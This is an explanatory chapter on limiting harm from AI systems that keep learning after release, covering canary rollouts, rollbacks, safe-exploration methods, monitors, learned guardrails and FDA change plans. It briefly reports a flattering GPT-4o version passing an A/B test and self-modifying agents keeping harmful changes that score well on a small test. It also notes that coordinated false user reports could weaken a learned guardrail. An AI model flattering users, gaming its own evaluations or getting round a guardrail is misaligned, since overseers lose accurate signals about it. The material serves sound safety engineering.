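Some faults appear only when real people rely on a system's answers, so neither a sandbox nor a silent trial will reveal them. A staged rollout lets such faults happen, but to a small share of users first. An airline with a new version of its refund agent could proceed like this:

1. It picks 1% of customers at random and sends them to the new version. Engineers call them the canary group, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas.
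2. The other customers keep the old version and serve as the comparison group.
3. Before starting, the airline writes down what it will measure and which results will stop the rollout, such as a clear rise in wrong refunds.
4. If the canary group does as well as the comparison group, the airline widens the release to 5%, then 25%, then everyone, and checks the results at each stage.
5. If the canary group does worse, the airline pauses and returns it to the old version. This is a rollback.

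Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large online services, shows why errors should be counted separately for the canary group, which gets the new version first, and for everyone else. Suppose the new version fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic. The error rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which could pass for ordinary variation, while the canary group's 20% rate is obvious. Comparing the whole service before and after a release is less reliable, because people may use it differently on a Sunday than on a Monday. Google also advises relying on clear signs of trouble, such as crashes, in the first small stage, and leaving subtler measurements for larger groups.

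New software and settings trigger most of Google's incidents, so it makes sense to check for problems at release, though these checks still miss many incidents. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those users notice.

### How many uses are enough?

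If a failure occurs independently with probability *p* in each use, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose people use CodeBot 10 million times a day. A 1% canary group then accounts for 100,000 uses a day.

| Failure rate | Chance that the canary shows one on the first day | Failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
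| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1% | 1 |

The developer can tolerate missing the one-in-a-million failure if it is a badly indented file. But if CodeBot deletes a customer's database, ten deletions a day is a disaster, and the first day of the canary would probably not have revealed the problem.

The failure rate could therefore still be quite high after a day without failures. Setting the chance of a clean run, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*. After 100,000 clean uses, that limit is 3 in 100,000, or 300 failures a day once everyone has the new version. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean uses, or 30 days with a 1% canary.

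A larger canary group reaches the first failure sooner, but it doesn't change how many failures happen before the first one comes to light. A one-in-a-million failure takes a million uses on average to appear, whoever the users are. A small group limits the damage between the first failure and when someone stops the release. If engineers need a day to notice and react, a full release causes about ten more failures in that time, while a 1% canary most likely causes none.

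When the old version also makes mistakes, the developer has to detect a difference between two error rates. Suppose the old CodeBot gets 1% of requests wrong and the new one 1.1%. In 10,000 uses, that means about 110 errors instead of 100, and chance alone often moves such a count by 10. In 100,000 uses, the new version makes about 1,100 errors instead of 1,000, and chance typically moves that count by only about 32, so the increase of 100 stands out. This assumes that someone can tell which answers were wrong.

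### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

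The test is also hard to pass. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are has only a 5% chance of causing none. Even a fleet ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed when some failures do occur:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
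|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that a fleet that is truly 20% safer should have an 80% chance of passing. Measuring injuries and crashes takes far fewer miles because they are much more common than deaths, so a staged rollout can measure them early. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer crashes requires a further assumption that the two fall together.

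Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At the same nonstop pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about 102 days and 11 billion in about 11 and a half years. But these are working taxis on public roads, so the company gathers the evidence only after the release it was supposed to justify. The calculation also assumes the driving software stays the same, and a company that updates it every few weeks never drives that far with one version.

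### What more users cannot fix

A million people using a new version for one day provide no evidence about what happens on the thirtieth day of use. If users slowly stop checking CodeBot's work, or mistakes accumulate in CodeBot's stored notes, a large canary group will not show the problem any sooner than a small one. Google recommends that a canary last at least as long as one complete piece of work, which means more than a month for the hospital's 30-day predictions.

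More users also don't help if nobody measures the harm. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed an A/B test that had plenty of satisfied users but didn't measure flattery. Google's calculation of what a canary puts at risk counts only failed requests, and a footnote excludes harms such as a data leak, so a version that answered every request promptly but showed customers each other's files would pass.

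The formula's assumption of independent uses can also fail badly. Suppose the new CodeBot corrupts a rare type of database that only 20 customers have, who each use it 50 times a day. Full release would cause 1,000 failures a day, and if these were spread evenly over all uses, there would be about ten on average in the canary group on its first day. But a canary group of 1% of customers has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of including none of the 20. In that case, running the canary for longer with the same customers would never reveal the fault. The developer could avoid this by choosing some canary customers to cover every type of database. Failures can also cluster in time. For example, a car's performance during a dry month is little evidence of how it handles floods.

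Checking the results too often causes false alarms. Suppose a statistical test wrongly flags a harmless update 5% of the time. If engineers run it on each day's new data for 20 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they rerun it every day on all the data so far, the tests overlap and the chance is about 25%, five times the intended rate. Watching many measurements has a similar effect, and Google suggests a dozen at most. It warns that staff may ignore or switch off a check that gives too many false alarms.

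Engineers can decide beforehand how many times they will check the rollout data, and require stronger evidence at each check than they would for a single one. With 20 checks, allowing a 0.25% chance of a false alarm at each keeps the total chance below 5%, but real faults take longer to detect. This caution makes sense for small differences in error rates, but a single deleted database is reason enough to stop the rollout immediately.

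### One car's mistake, corrected in every car

A company that controls its whole fleet can respond to a fault everywhere quickly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records that the company restricted all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles the same day. It used weather controls and altered maps to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Because Waymo owns the cars, nobody had to bring one to a garage. Waymo's safety board decided on a formal recall four days later.

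One car's error led Waymo to protect thousands of others by restricting where and when they could drive. The cars had not learned to recognise when water was too deep, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

Cars that run the same software make the same mistakes. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving, wrote new software, and installed it on every driverless vehicle between 16 and 29 June.

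The correction reached the whole fleet, but it did not fully work. Rivers reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November, and Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the agency cited the failure of the earlier corrective steps. Waymo then took its cars off freeways across the country and issued another recall, again without a permanent remedy. The company also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That can be true despite these incidents, because an average over all driving can hide a fault that appears only beside a closed lane.

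### When the approved version keeps changing

A staged rollout relies on everyone eventually getting the version that the canary group tried. Waymo's fleet comes close to meeting this condition, since a car's software stays the same until the company replaces it. An adaptive system meets it only at the start, because the system changes as it is used. A good week in the canary group is little evidence about the second month, when each customer's CodeBot has collected notes that no canary copy had.

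The developer could keep the canary group several weeks ahead of everyone else, so that slow changes appear there first. This would work to the extent that other customers teach CodeBot the same kinds of things as the canary group does. It would also help to leave a few customers on a frozen version, because changes are harder to detect by comparison with a version that is also learning.

The two groups can also affect each other. In Google's example, a customer's first request goes to the canary and the second goes to the old version, and the canary's answer may change what the customer asks next. A shared memory connects the groups more directly. If the canary writes a bad note and the old version reads it, both get worse, so the difference between them stays small and the release looks safe. Google therefore recommends checking both groups against fixed standards as well as against each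 other.

Rapid updates leave little time for any of this. If CodeBot had a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, a 1% canary that ran for the whole interval would cover about 21,000 uses. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about one in 7,000, or more than 1,400 failures a day across the service. Five hours also covers only part of a working day. Jackson and colleagues say Composer currently gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. A five-hour canary could then end before many of its tasks were finished.

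Running several canaries at once would allow more time for each, but Google strongly advises against it because the results contaminate each other. Google generally favours small, frequent releases because each contains fewer changes and is easier to reverse. This helps when a release breaks something visibly, but less when performance declines gradually. If each update raises the error rate by half a percent of its current value, a canary of this size will not detect the change, but after 100 updates, or about three weeks, the error rate will be 65% higher. A developer can catch this by also comparing each new checkpoint with one from at least a month earlier.

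### The file that skipped the stages

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a careful staged rollout procedure in 2025, but one machine-learning component did not go through it. The company uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a "feature file", a list of traits to consider, which Cloudflare regenerated every five minutes to keep up with new kinds of bot.

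Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage of 18 November to a permissions change in the database that produced the file. A query began returning duplicate entries, and the list grew from about 60 features to more than the software's limit of 200. The software crashed when it read the file, and people trying to visit customers' websites saw error pages.

Engineers were introducing the database change gradually, but every file it produced went to the whole network at once. Every five minutes, the network received a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database answered the query, so it kept recovering and failing again. This pattern made engineers suspect an attack. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them three minutes later, but staff did not stop the new files until 14:24. They then distributed an old file, and most traffic was flowing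 normally by 14:30.

Some customers were on an older version of the software. It didn't crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. A canary test that detected only crashes would have missed this failure.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains why the company's safeguards didn't stop the file. New software went first to employees, then to free customers, then to growing shares of other customers, and the system reversed the release automatically if something looked wrong. Changes to settings and data files skipped these stages because attackers change their methods quickly and Cloudflare wanted to respond within seconds. On 5 December, a second change of this kind took down 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to update its whole network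 almost instantly.

By the spring of 2026 Cloudflare had built a tool that releases such files gradually, monitors the effects and reverses bad changes. If the software can't read a new file, it now keeps using the old one, or lets traffic through if there isn't one. The company expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Gradual release slightly slows the response to new bots, and where updates go to free customers first, those customers are the first exposed to any faults. A file of the right length with badly chosen features could still be read without error, and the staged release would catch it only if Cloudflare measured how well the model distinguished bots from people.

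### What a rollback restores

Old weights are the easiest thing to restore. A developer can do it quickly by keeping the previous checkpoint running on a second set of servers and redirecting requests to it, but this requires twice the hardware. Without the spare servers, restoring the weights can take longer. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was slow partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

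Developers have to roll back a system's memories separately from its weights. Suppose a faulty version of CodeBot wrongly records in its notes, over three days, that a team stores times in local time. If the developer restores only Monday's weights, the old version will read those notes and repeat the mistake. Restoring Monday's memories too would delete the correct notes from those three days. A log of each note's source, like the one in Anthropic's memory service, would let the developer remove only the suspect notes. This would still leave any later notes that a sound version had based on them, so the log would also have to record which notes the system had read before writing each new one.

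Neither rollback reverses what the system has already done. Cloudflare's file was easy to replace, but after the company restored the old one, a backlog of people trying to log in overloaded the customer dashboard until about 15:30, and engineers were restarting other services until 17:06. The outage had also locked some staff out of the tools they needed for repairs, because those tools relied on Cloudflare's own security products. The company has since created backup access to 18 important services, and in April 2026 it rehearsed an emergency with more than 200 employees.

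An agent's actions can be harder to reverse than a queue of logins. The airline might recover a mistaken refund, but it can't take back a passenger's medical details once the agent has emailed them to a stranger. It could hold the canary agent's refunds and emails for a day so that a rollback could still cancel them. But customers in the canary group would wait longer for their money, and the airline would have to spot the fault within that day.

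## Can the errors made while learning be bounded in advance?

A staged rollout limits how many people encounter a faulty version, but someone has to encounter it before the company can find the fault. An operator would rather know beforehand how much damage a system could do while it learns.

Suppose the airline's refund agent asks every customer for a receipt. It might do better to skip the receipt for claims under $50, but the only way to find out is to try this on some customers, a few of whom will cheat. The airline can afford those losses, but it can't let the agent experiment with emailing one passenger's medical details to another. In what researchers call the problem of safe exploration, a learner has to try actions whose results are uncertain, but there are some it must never try even once.

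The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then, which offers no protection against harmful errors. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) describes a language-model agent with a learned gate that decides when to run extra trial steps. To keep learning after release, the agent can override the gate at random, starting at 10% of the time and falling to zero after 100 tasks. The researchers warn that some of these random choices do harm, and they recommend leaving the overrides off where conditions are stable.

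Other methods do guarantee a bound on errors, but each relies on something the operator knows before learning starts, such as how much harm a mistake would do, which actions to forbid, or one setting that already works. If the operator is wrong about this, the guarantee does not hold.

### A limit on average cost

A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical description of a task. It lists the states a system can be in, the actions it can take and the reward for each, and it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process also gives actions a cost. The learner then looks for a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that solves

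maximise *J*<sub>R</sub>(π) subject to *J*<sub>C</sub>(π) ≤ *d*

where *J*<sub>R</sub> is the expected reward, *J*<sub>C</sub> the expected cost and *d* the limit.

Suppose the refund agent can either pay immediately or check each claim first. Paying immediately satisfies 90% of customers but wrongly pays out an average of $5 per request. Checking first satisfies 70% and wrongly pays out an average of $1. If the limit on the average loss is $2 per request, the best policy is to pay immediately on a random quarter of requests and check the rest. The average loss is then 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = $2, and 75% of customers are satisfied. But two customers with identical claims may be treated differently, which is one of the things the airline's managers meant by "unpredictable".

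A limit on average cost also allows a single very large loss. An agent that wrongly pays out $1 million once in a million requests loses $1 per request on average, which is half the limit. At 1,000 requests a day, the airline can expect such a payout about once every three years. Lowering the limit to 50 cents would make such payouts half as frequent but would not rule them out.

In theory, the limit can hold throughout learning, not just at the end. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) showed that a certain kind of update is guaranteed to improve the reward and respect the constraints. The algorithm used in the experiments only approximates that update. It trained neural networks with thousands of weights on control tasks, and the networks approximately satisfied their constraints.

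### Blocking forbidden actions

If some actions must never happen, the operator can put a checker between the learner and its environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues call this a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The operator writes rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "never pay a refund before the identity check has passed". An algorithm builds the shield from these rules and a simplified model of the environment, and the shield stops the learner from breaking the rules.

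The shield needs access only to the learner's inputs and outputs, so it works the same way however much the learner changes. In the researchers' tests, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better.

The main drawback of a shield is that someone must give it at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when. Suppose the airline forbids its agent from paying out more than $100,000 a day. The bank reports $90,000 paid so far, but the agent has approved another $5,000 that the bank has not yet processed. If the agent then tries to issue a $9,000 refund, a shield whose model leaves out pending payments would allow it, and the day's total would reach $104,000. A shield also cannot prevent a disaster that nobody thought to write a rule against.

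### Waiting for enough evidence

In conservative improvement, the operator keeps the current version until there is good evidence that a new one is better. Usually this means that the lower end of a confidence interval for the improvement is above zero. The operator does not need a list of dangers to use this method.

Suppose the airline compares two versions of its agent on 1,000 past requests. The new version handles 3 percentage points more of them correctly, with a 95% margin of error of 4 points. The true difference could plausibly be between a loss of 1 point and a gain of 7, so the airline keeps the old version and collects more data. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so reducing it to 3 points takes (4/3)² ≈ 1.78 times as many, or about 1,800. If the estimated gain is still 3 points, the airline can then approve the update. But estimates vary, and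 if the true gain is exactly 3 points, the airline will approve the update only about half the time with a test of this size. An 80% chance of approval takes about 3,600 requests, and customers keep getting the worse version while the airline collects them.

Many agents that rewrite their own instructions follow a looser rule and keep any change that raises their score on a small test. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small Qwen2.5 models answering mathematics and science questions. The agents judged every proposed change on the same 40 questions, and a separate set of 120 was used to check whether the changes they kept had helped. When no real improvement was available, the agents still made 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these were useless or harmful, and the weakest model's score fell by 4.9 percentage points.

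PACE replaces the rule with a betting game. It gives both versions the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its current stake on the new version for each remaining question, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better, the game is at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. PACE accepts the change only if the stake gets that high, which takes eight wins with no losses or ten wins with one loss. Because the 1 in 20 limit covers the whole game, the agent can check the stake after every question without raising the risk of accepting a change that is no improvement. Checking an ordinary test repeatedly would raise that risk.

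In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction that an agent could remove. The looser rule kept about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% did not help. PACE kept only the change that removed the instruction. When removing the instruction helped less, PACE gained 14 points, compared with 18 for the looser rule.

PACE's 5% limit applies to each proposed change, so an agent that tests 100 useless changes could accept about five. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead divides one 5% error budget among all the tests the system will ever run. One way is to allow an error probability of 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)] on the *k*th test, which is 2.5% on the first, 0.83% on the second and 0.42% on the third. These probabilities add up to no more than 5%, however many tests the system runs.

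A shared error budget makes later improvements less likely to be accepted. In one calculation, a change with a modest real benefit had a 28.7% chance of acceptance at the usual 5% level, but only 4.6% if it was the tenth change tested under the shared budget. The shared budget also didn't always improve results. In a test on settings for a numerical calculation, accepting changes after a quick check led to at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. The shared budget led to none in 2,000 runs, but so did a separate 5% test for each change, which gave slightly better final results with fewer evaluations.

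These gates guarantee only average performance, so they can approve a change that makes some cases worse. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose written guidance had stopped working for internet search trends. An update to the guidance passed the gate and fixed those forecasts, but it slightly worsened forecasts of commodity prices and exchange rates. Using the new guidance only for search trends gave the best results.

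A gate can also miss harm that two changes cause together. For example, CodeBot might gain a tool for editing the live database, and later a note telling it to delete unused tables without asking. Each change could pass a test on its own. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) therefore recommends tracking how each accepted update affects an agent's memory, instructions and tools, and examining how these interact. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

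### Searching outward from a safe setting

Sometimes an operator has one setting that works and wants to find a better one without causing a crash. SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015) tests only settings that earlier results suggest are safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applies SafeOpt to small four-rotor drones, starting from controller settings known to be safe.

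Suppose a drone has a gain of 5, its flight scores 80 out of 100, and a score below 50 means it might crash. The engineer believes that changing the gain by 1 changes the score by at most 10. If that is right, every gain from 2 to 8 will score at least 50. The drone then flies with a gain of 8 and scores 75, so gains up to 10.5 also count as safe, and the search continues from there.

SafeOpt replaces the engineer's fixed figure with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty range for each untested setting. It treats a setting as safe if even the worst value in that range is acceptable. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region, it tests the one with the widest range.

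SafeOpt needs at least one safe setting to begin, as *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) notes. The user also has to choose the width of the uncertainty range, and if it is too narrow, dangerous settings will look safe. A model that assumes gradual change won't predict a sudden failure, like those of the adaptive controllers of the 1980s, which could work well up to a critical gain and go out of control just beyond it. The search can also miss the best setting. If the drone would fly best at a gain of 20 but crashes anywhere between 12 and 15, SafeOpt should stop at 12.

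### A simple controller in reserve

In all of these methods the learner keeps control, within limits. Engineers can also use the Simplex design, in which a complex controller does the everyday work, a monitor watches the machine, and a simpler controller that engineers have already verified takes over when the system approaches a limit.

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a paper for the ESREL safety conference, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that this makes adaptive AI usable in safety-critical systems. Testing alone can't show that a large neural network is safe enough for such work, and formally verifying one isn't practical. But if the monitor and the old controller can keep the machine safe whatever the AI does, nobody has to prove anything about the AI, even if it keeps learning.

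Winther and Fredriksen consider two cases. Some plants already have an independent safety system, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. A bad decision by the AI would then cause an unnecessary shutdown, which is expensive but not dangerous, and the monitor is there to keep such shutdowns rare. In other plants, safety depends on the controller itself. The engineers then have to show that the monitor will detect trouble early enough, that the old controller can recover from whatever state the plant is in when it takes over, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the old controller.

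Whether the monitor can act early enough depends on how quickly the machine changes. Suppose a furnace must stay below 900 °C and can heat up by 5 °C per second. If the monitor checks every two seconds and the old controller needs four seconds to stop the rise, the temperature could climb 30 °C before it levels off. The monitor must therefore switch to the old controller at 870 °C. If the furnace is most efficient at 885 °C, the AI cannot run it there, however well it learns.

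That lost efficiency is part of the loss in performance, and the company also has to build the monitor and document that the parts are independent. Winther and Fredriksen prefer a monitor that tracks the machine's state, because it can wait until the last possible moment to intervene. A monitor that checks each of the AI's decisions would reject any it didn't recognise as acceptable, including ones better than the old controller's.

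The design also requires a simple controller that can handle the task. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could use AI for smooth driving and leave collision avoidance to radar and simple rules. Such rules might stop a car from hitting a truck, but they would probably not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI may be the only realistic option for some tasks, including autonomous driving.

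### What carries over to language models?

Pacchiardi and colleagues say that shielding and constrained decision processes require a formalism that does not transfer cleanly to general-purpose models that keep learning. A furnace's state is a few numbers, and everyone agrees that 950 °C is too hot, but the state of a conversation includes what the user knows and intends, which the system can't observe. CodeBot could write the same program for a security tester and for a thief, so checking only the program can't determine which request to refuse.

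Shields work better where a model acts through software. A program can check a payment's amount and recipient without understanding the conversation. The refund cap described earlier is a simple shield. The airline can also send customers to a human once the day's refunds approach a limit, which is a version of the Simplex design. Emails are harder to shield because sending one takes a single step, so the monitor has no later chance to intervene, and it would have to recognise every kind of private information in advance.

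Conservative improvement transfers most easily, since it requires only a way to score two versions on the same tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds a gate based on this comparison to an agent that modifies the software around a frozen model. With the gate and several other additions, one strong model solved 34 of 52 programming tasks instead of 29, and another solved 28 instead of 24. These figures come from single runs, so chance could explain much of the difference.

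SafeOpt is the hardest to apply because it requires an estimate of how much behaviour can change when a setting changes slightly. Nobody has a reliable estimate for large language models, where one added sentence can turn a refusal into an answer.

### Learning the rules instead of the task

If an operator can't list every forbidden outcome, the checker could learn some of them. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, May 2026) does this for guardrails, which are separate models that decide whether to allow or refuse an agent's next action. It leaves the base guardrail unchanged and turns users' reports of mistakes into written rules. The guardrail then uses the relevant rules in later decisions.

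A rule based on one report may be wrong, so LiSA waits for more evidence before using a broad rule. It cautiously estimates how often the rule is right, using a figure that has only a 5% chance of being too high. After *s* reports that support the rule and none that contradict it, this figure is 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)). It is 22% after one report, 54.9% after four and 60.7% after five. The default threshold is 55%, so LiSA starts using the rule after five supporting reports, or about seven if one report contradicts it.

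LiSA also writes narrow rules where similar cases have different answers. For example, telling someone that a friend attended a public lecture is usually fine, but it may not be if the lecture was at a fringe event. These narrow rules don't have to pass the threshold, and LiSA can create one from just two cases.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 decisions a day about privacy or harmful requests. This table shows scores from 0 to 1 on separate test cases, giving equal weight to cases the guardrail should allow and cases it should refuse. ReasoningBank, an earlier method, also learns broad rules, but without a threshold.

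| Guardrail | All reports correct | 10% of reports wrong | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The threshold mattered most when reports were unreliable. When 20% of reports were wrong, LiSA scored 0.854 without the threshold. But the researchers chose at random which reports to make wrong, and people who wanted to weaken a guardrail would coordinate their false reports. Five matching false reports could be enough to establish a broad rule that allows something harmful. Kim and colleagues also say that their mathematics covers individual parts of the method and does not guarantee how the whole guardrail behaves.

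Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCoEvo*, go further and let the guardrail's weights change too, while the model that does the work stays frozen. The written safety rules change after every task, and the guardrail is trained less often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Over a sequence of 1,024 test tasks, 28.4% ended unsafely with no learning, 18.0% when only the rules changed, and 14.0% when the guardrail was trained as well. The agent also completed far more tasks, so it didn't become safer just by refusing. This is a large improvement, but nothing in the method guarantees an upper limit on the share of tasks that end unsafely.

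### Limits on drift

Developers can also limit how far an update moves a model from a version they have tested. *STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) sets a budget for the distance between the new weights and the old ones. A penalty pulls the weights back, growing stronger while they exceed the budget and fading once they are within it so that the model can learn.

The budget comes with a guarantee for certain image classifiers, which choose the category with the highest score. Suppose each score can change by at most *C* times the distance the weights move. The gap between the right category's score and a rival's can then shrink by at most 2*C* times that distance, because one score can fall while the other rises. If the gap is 0.5 and *C* is 2, moving the weights by 0.1 shrinks the gap by at most 0.4, so the answer stays the same.

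Li and colleagues taught a model 100 image tasks one after another. Its final accuracy over all the tasks was 0.66% with ordinary training and 73.1% with the drift limit, compared with 79.9% when it learned all the tasks at once. They tested only image models and models that link images to text, and trained only small added parts of each.

The budget also resets with each task, so many small changes could add up to a large one. *HERD* (2026), a method for language models, sets two budgets, one measured from the previous checkpoint and one from the original model. It measures drift by how much the model's next-word probabilities change on fixed sets of prompts. The set with the most drift has to stay within the budget, so small changes elsewhere can't mask a large change in one kind of work.

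Hoy and Celik put a gate after training instead. Their *STABLE* (2025), a different method with the same name, checks each weight update for signs of forgetting, then accepts it, scales it down or rejects it. They tested three measures of forgetting on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model: how many old questions it now got wrong, how much confidence it had lost, and how far its word probabilities had moved. Each run had only eight updates, and drift built up steadily with all three measures. Total drift was similar across them, but the gate that counted wrong answers gave the largest gain in performance. An operator who can check what a model still gets right should therefore do so rather than rely on a measure of distance alone.

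### Automatic pauses

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two further controls. "Gated adaptation", the limit on accumulated experience mentioned earlier, halts a system's learning before forecasts become unreliable. Circuit-breakers pause or reverse learning when a monitor finds that the system is becoming unpredictable or moving towards behaviour that nobody has examined. Nobody seems to have tested either control on a deployed general-purpose system.

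A simple circuit-breaker wouldn't need a forecast. Suppose that each night a developer gives every customer's copy of CodeBot 200 requests it should refuse. A healthy copy refuses 98% of them, and the developer pauses learning in any copy that refuses fewer than 190. The test would pause about 0.25% of healthy copies by chance, or 2,500 a night in a service with a million customers. It would also require 200 million answers a night, so the developer would probably check only the copies that had changed most.

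A developer could let the monitor pause learning automatically but have a person decide whether to roll back what the copy has learned. A mistaken pause does little harm, because the copy keeps working and only stops learning until someone looks at it, while a mistaken rollback could delete months of useful lessons.

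## What do regulators allow a system to change after approval?

A developer can decide for itself what CodeBot may learn, but a company that makes software for reading X-rays in the United States also has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale. The FDA bases its decision on tests of one version, so if the company later retrains the software on new images, it may have to apply again, even if the new version is better.

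### Locked algorithms

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A frozen language model would not meet the first condition, because its answers to the same input can vary.

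The AI devices that the FDA had authorised by then were typically locked, and the agency acknowledged that its traditional approach was not designed for software that adapts. The paper sorted the changes a maker might want into three groups. Some improve performance, such as retraining on more patients of the same kind. Others alter the inputs, for example by accepting scans from another manufacturer's CT scanner. The rest change what the device is for, such as extending its use from adults to children.

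The FDA suggested that device makers could describe future changes in their original application and, if the agency agreed, make them without applying again. Congress wrote this arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022. Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also believes that most changes to the conditions or patients a device is meant for are too hard to judge in advance.

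### What a change plan contains

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August. It asks for the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 version:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
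- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The 2024 version advises makers to include only a few specific changes that they can test, so "the device will improve with experience" would be far too vague. The maker must also state whether software will install the changes automatically or a person will carry out or check some of the steps. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how much such an update can change. A plan can provide for yearly or continuous updates, which can be the same everywhere or different at each hospital.

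US rules therefore don't prohibit a device that learns from every patient, provided the maker can describe the learning precisely enough for the FDA to assess it beforehand. In practice, makers generally keep their devices locked after release, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026).

A maker also has to decide which earlier version to compare an update with. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to reduce false alarms, and the plan lets the updated monitor detect slightly fewer emergencies than the original device. Comparing every update with the original, instead of the previous version, stops small losses from building up.

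### An image reader and a new X-ray machine

Another of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and marks the urgent ones for the radiologist to read first. The maker designed and tested it for particular X-ray machines. The plan covers retraining the model to catch more misplaced tubes and using the software with additional machines.

The FDA doesn't give figures, so suppose the plan allows a new machine only if the software's detection rate on it is within 5 percentage points of the rate on the old machines, with 95% confidence. The maker collects 400 X-rays of misplaced tubes from the old machines and 400 from the new one. The software catches 92% of the first set and 91% of the second. The margin of error on the difference is 3.9 points, so the true change could range from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 2.9, and the new machine passes. With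 only 100 X-rays in each set, the margin would be 7.7 points and the new machine would fail with the same detection rates. If one X-ray in 20 shows a misplaced tube, the maker needs about 8,000 X-rays from the new machine to find 400.

A new brand of machine can justify this much work, because a change of image format alone made the Toronto kidney model described earlier fail.

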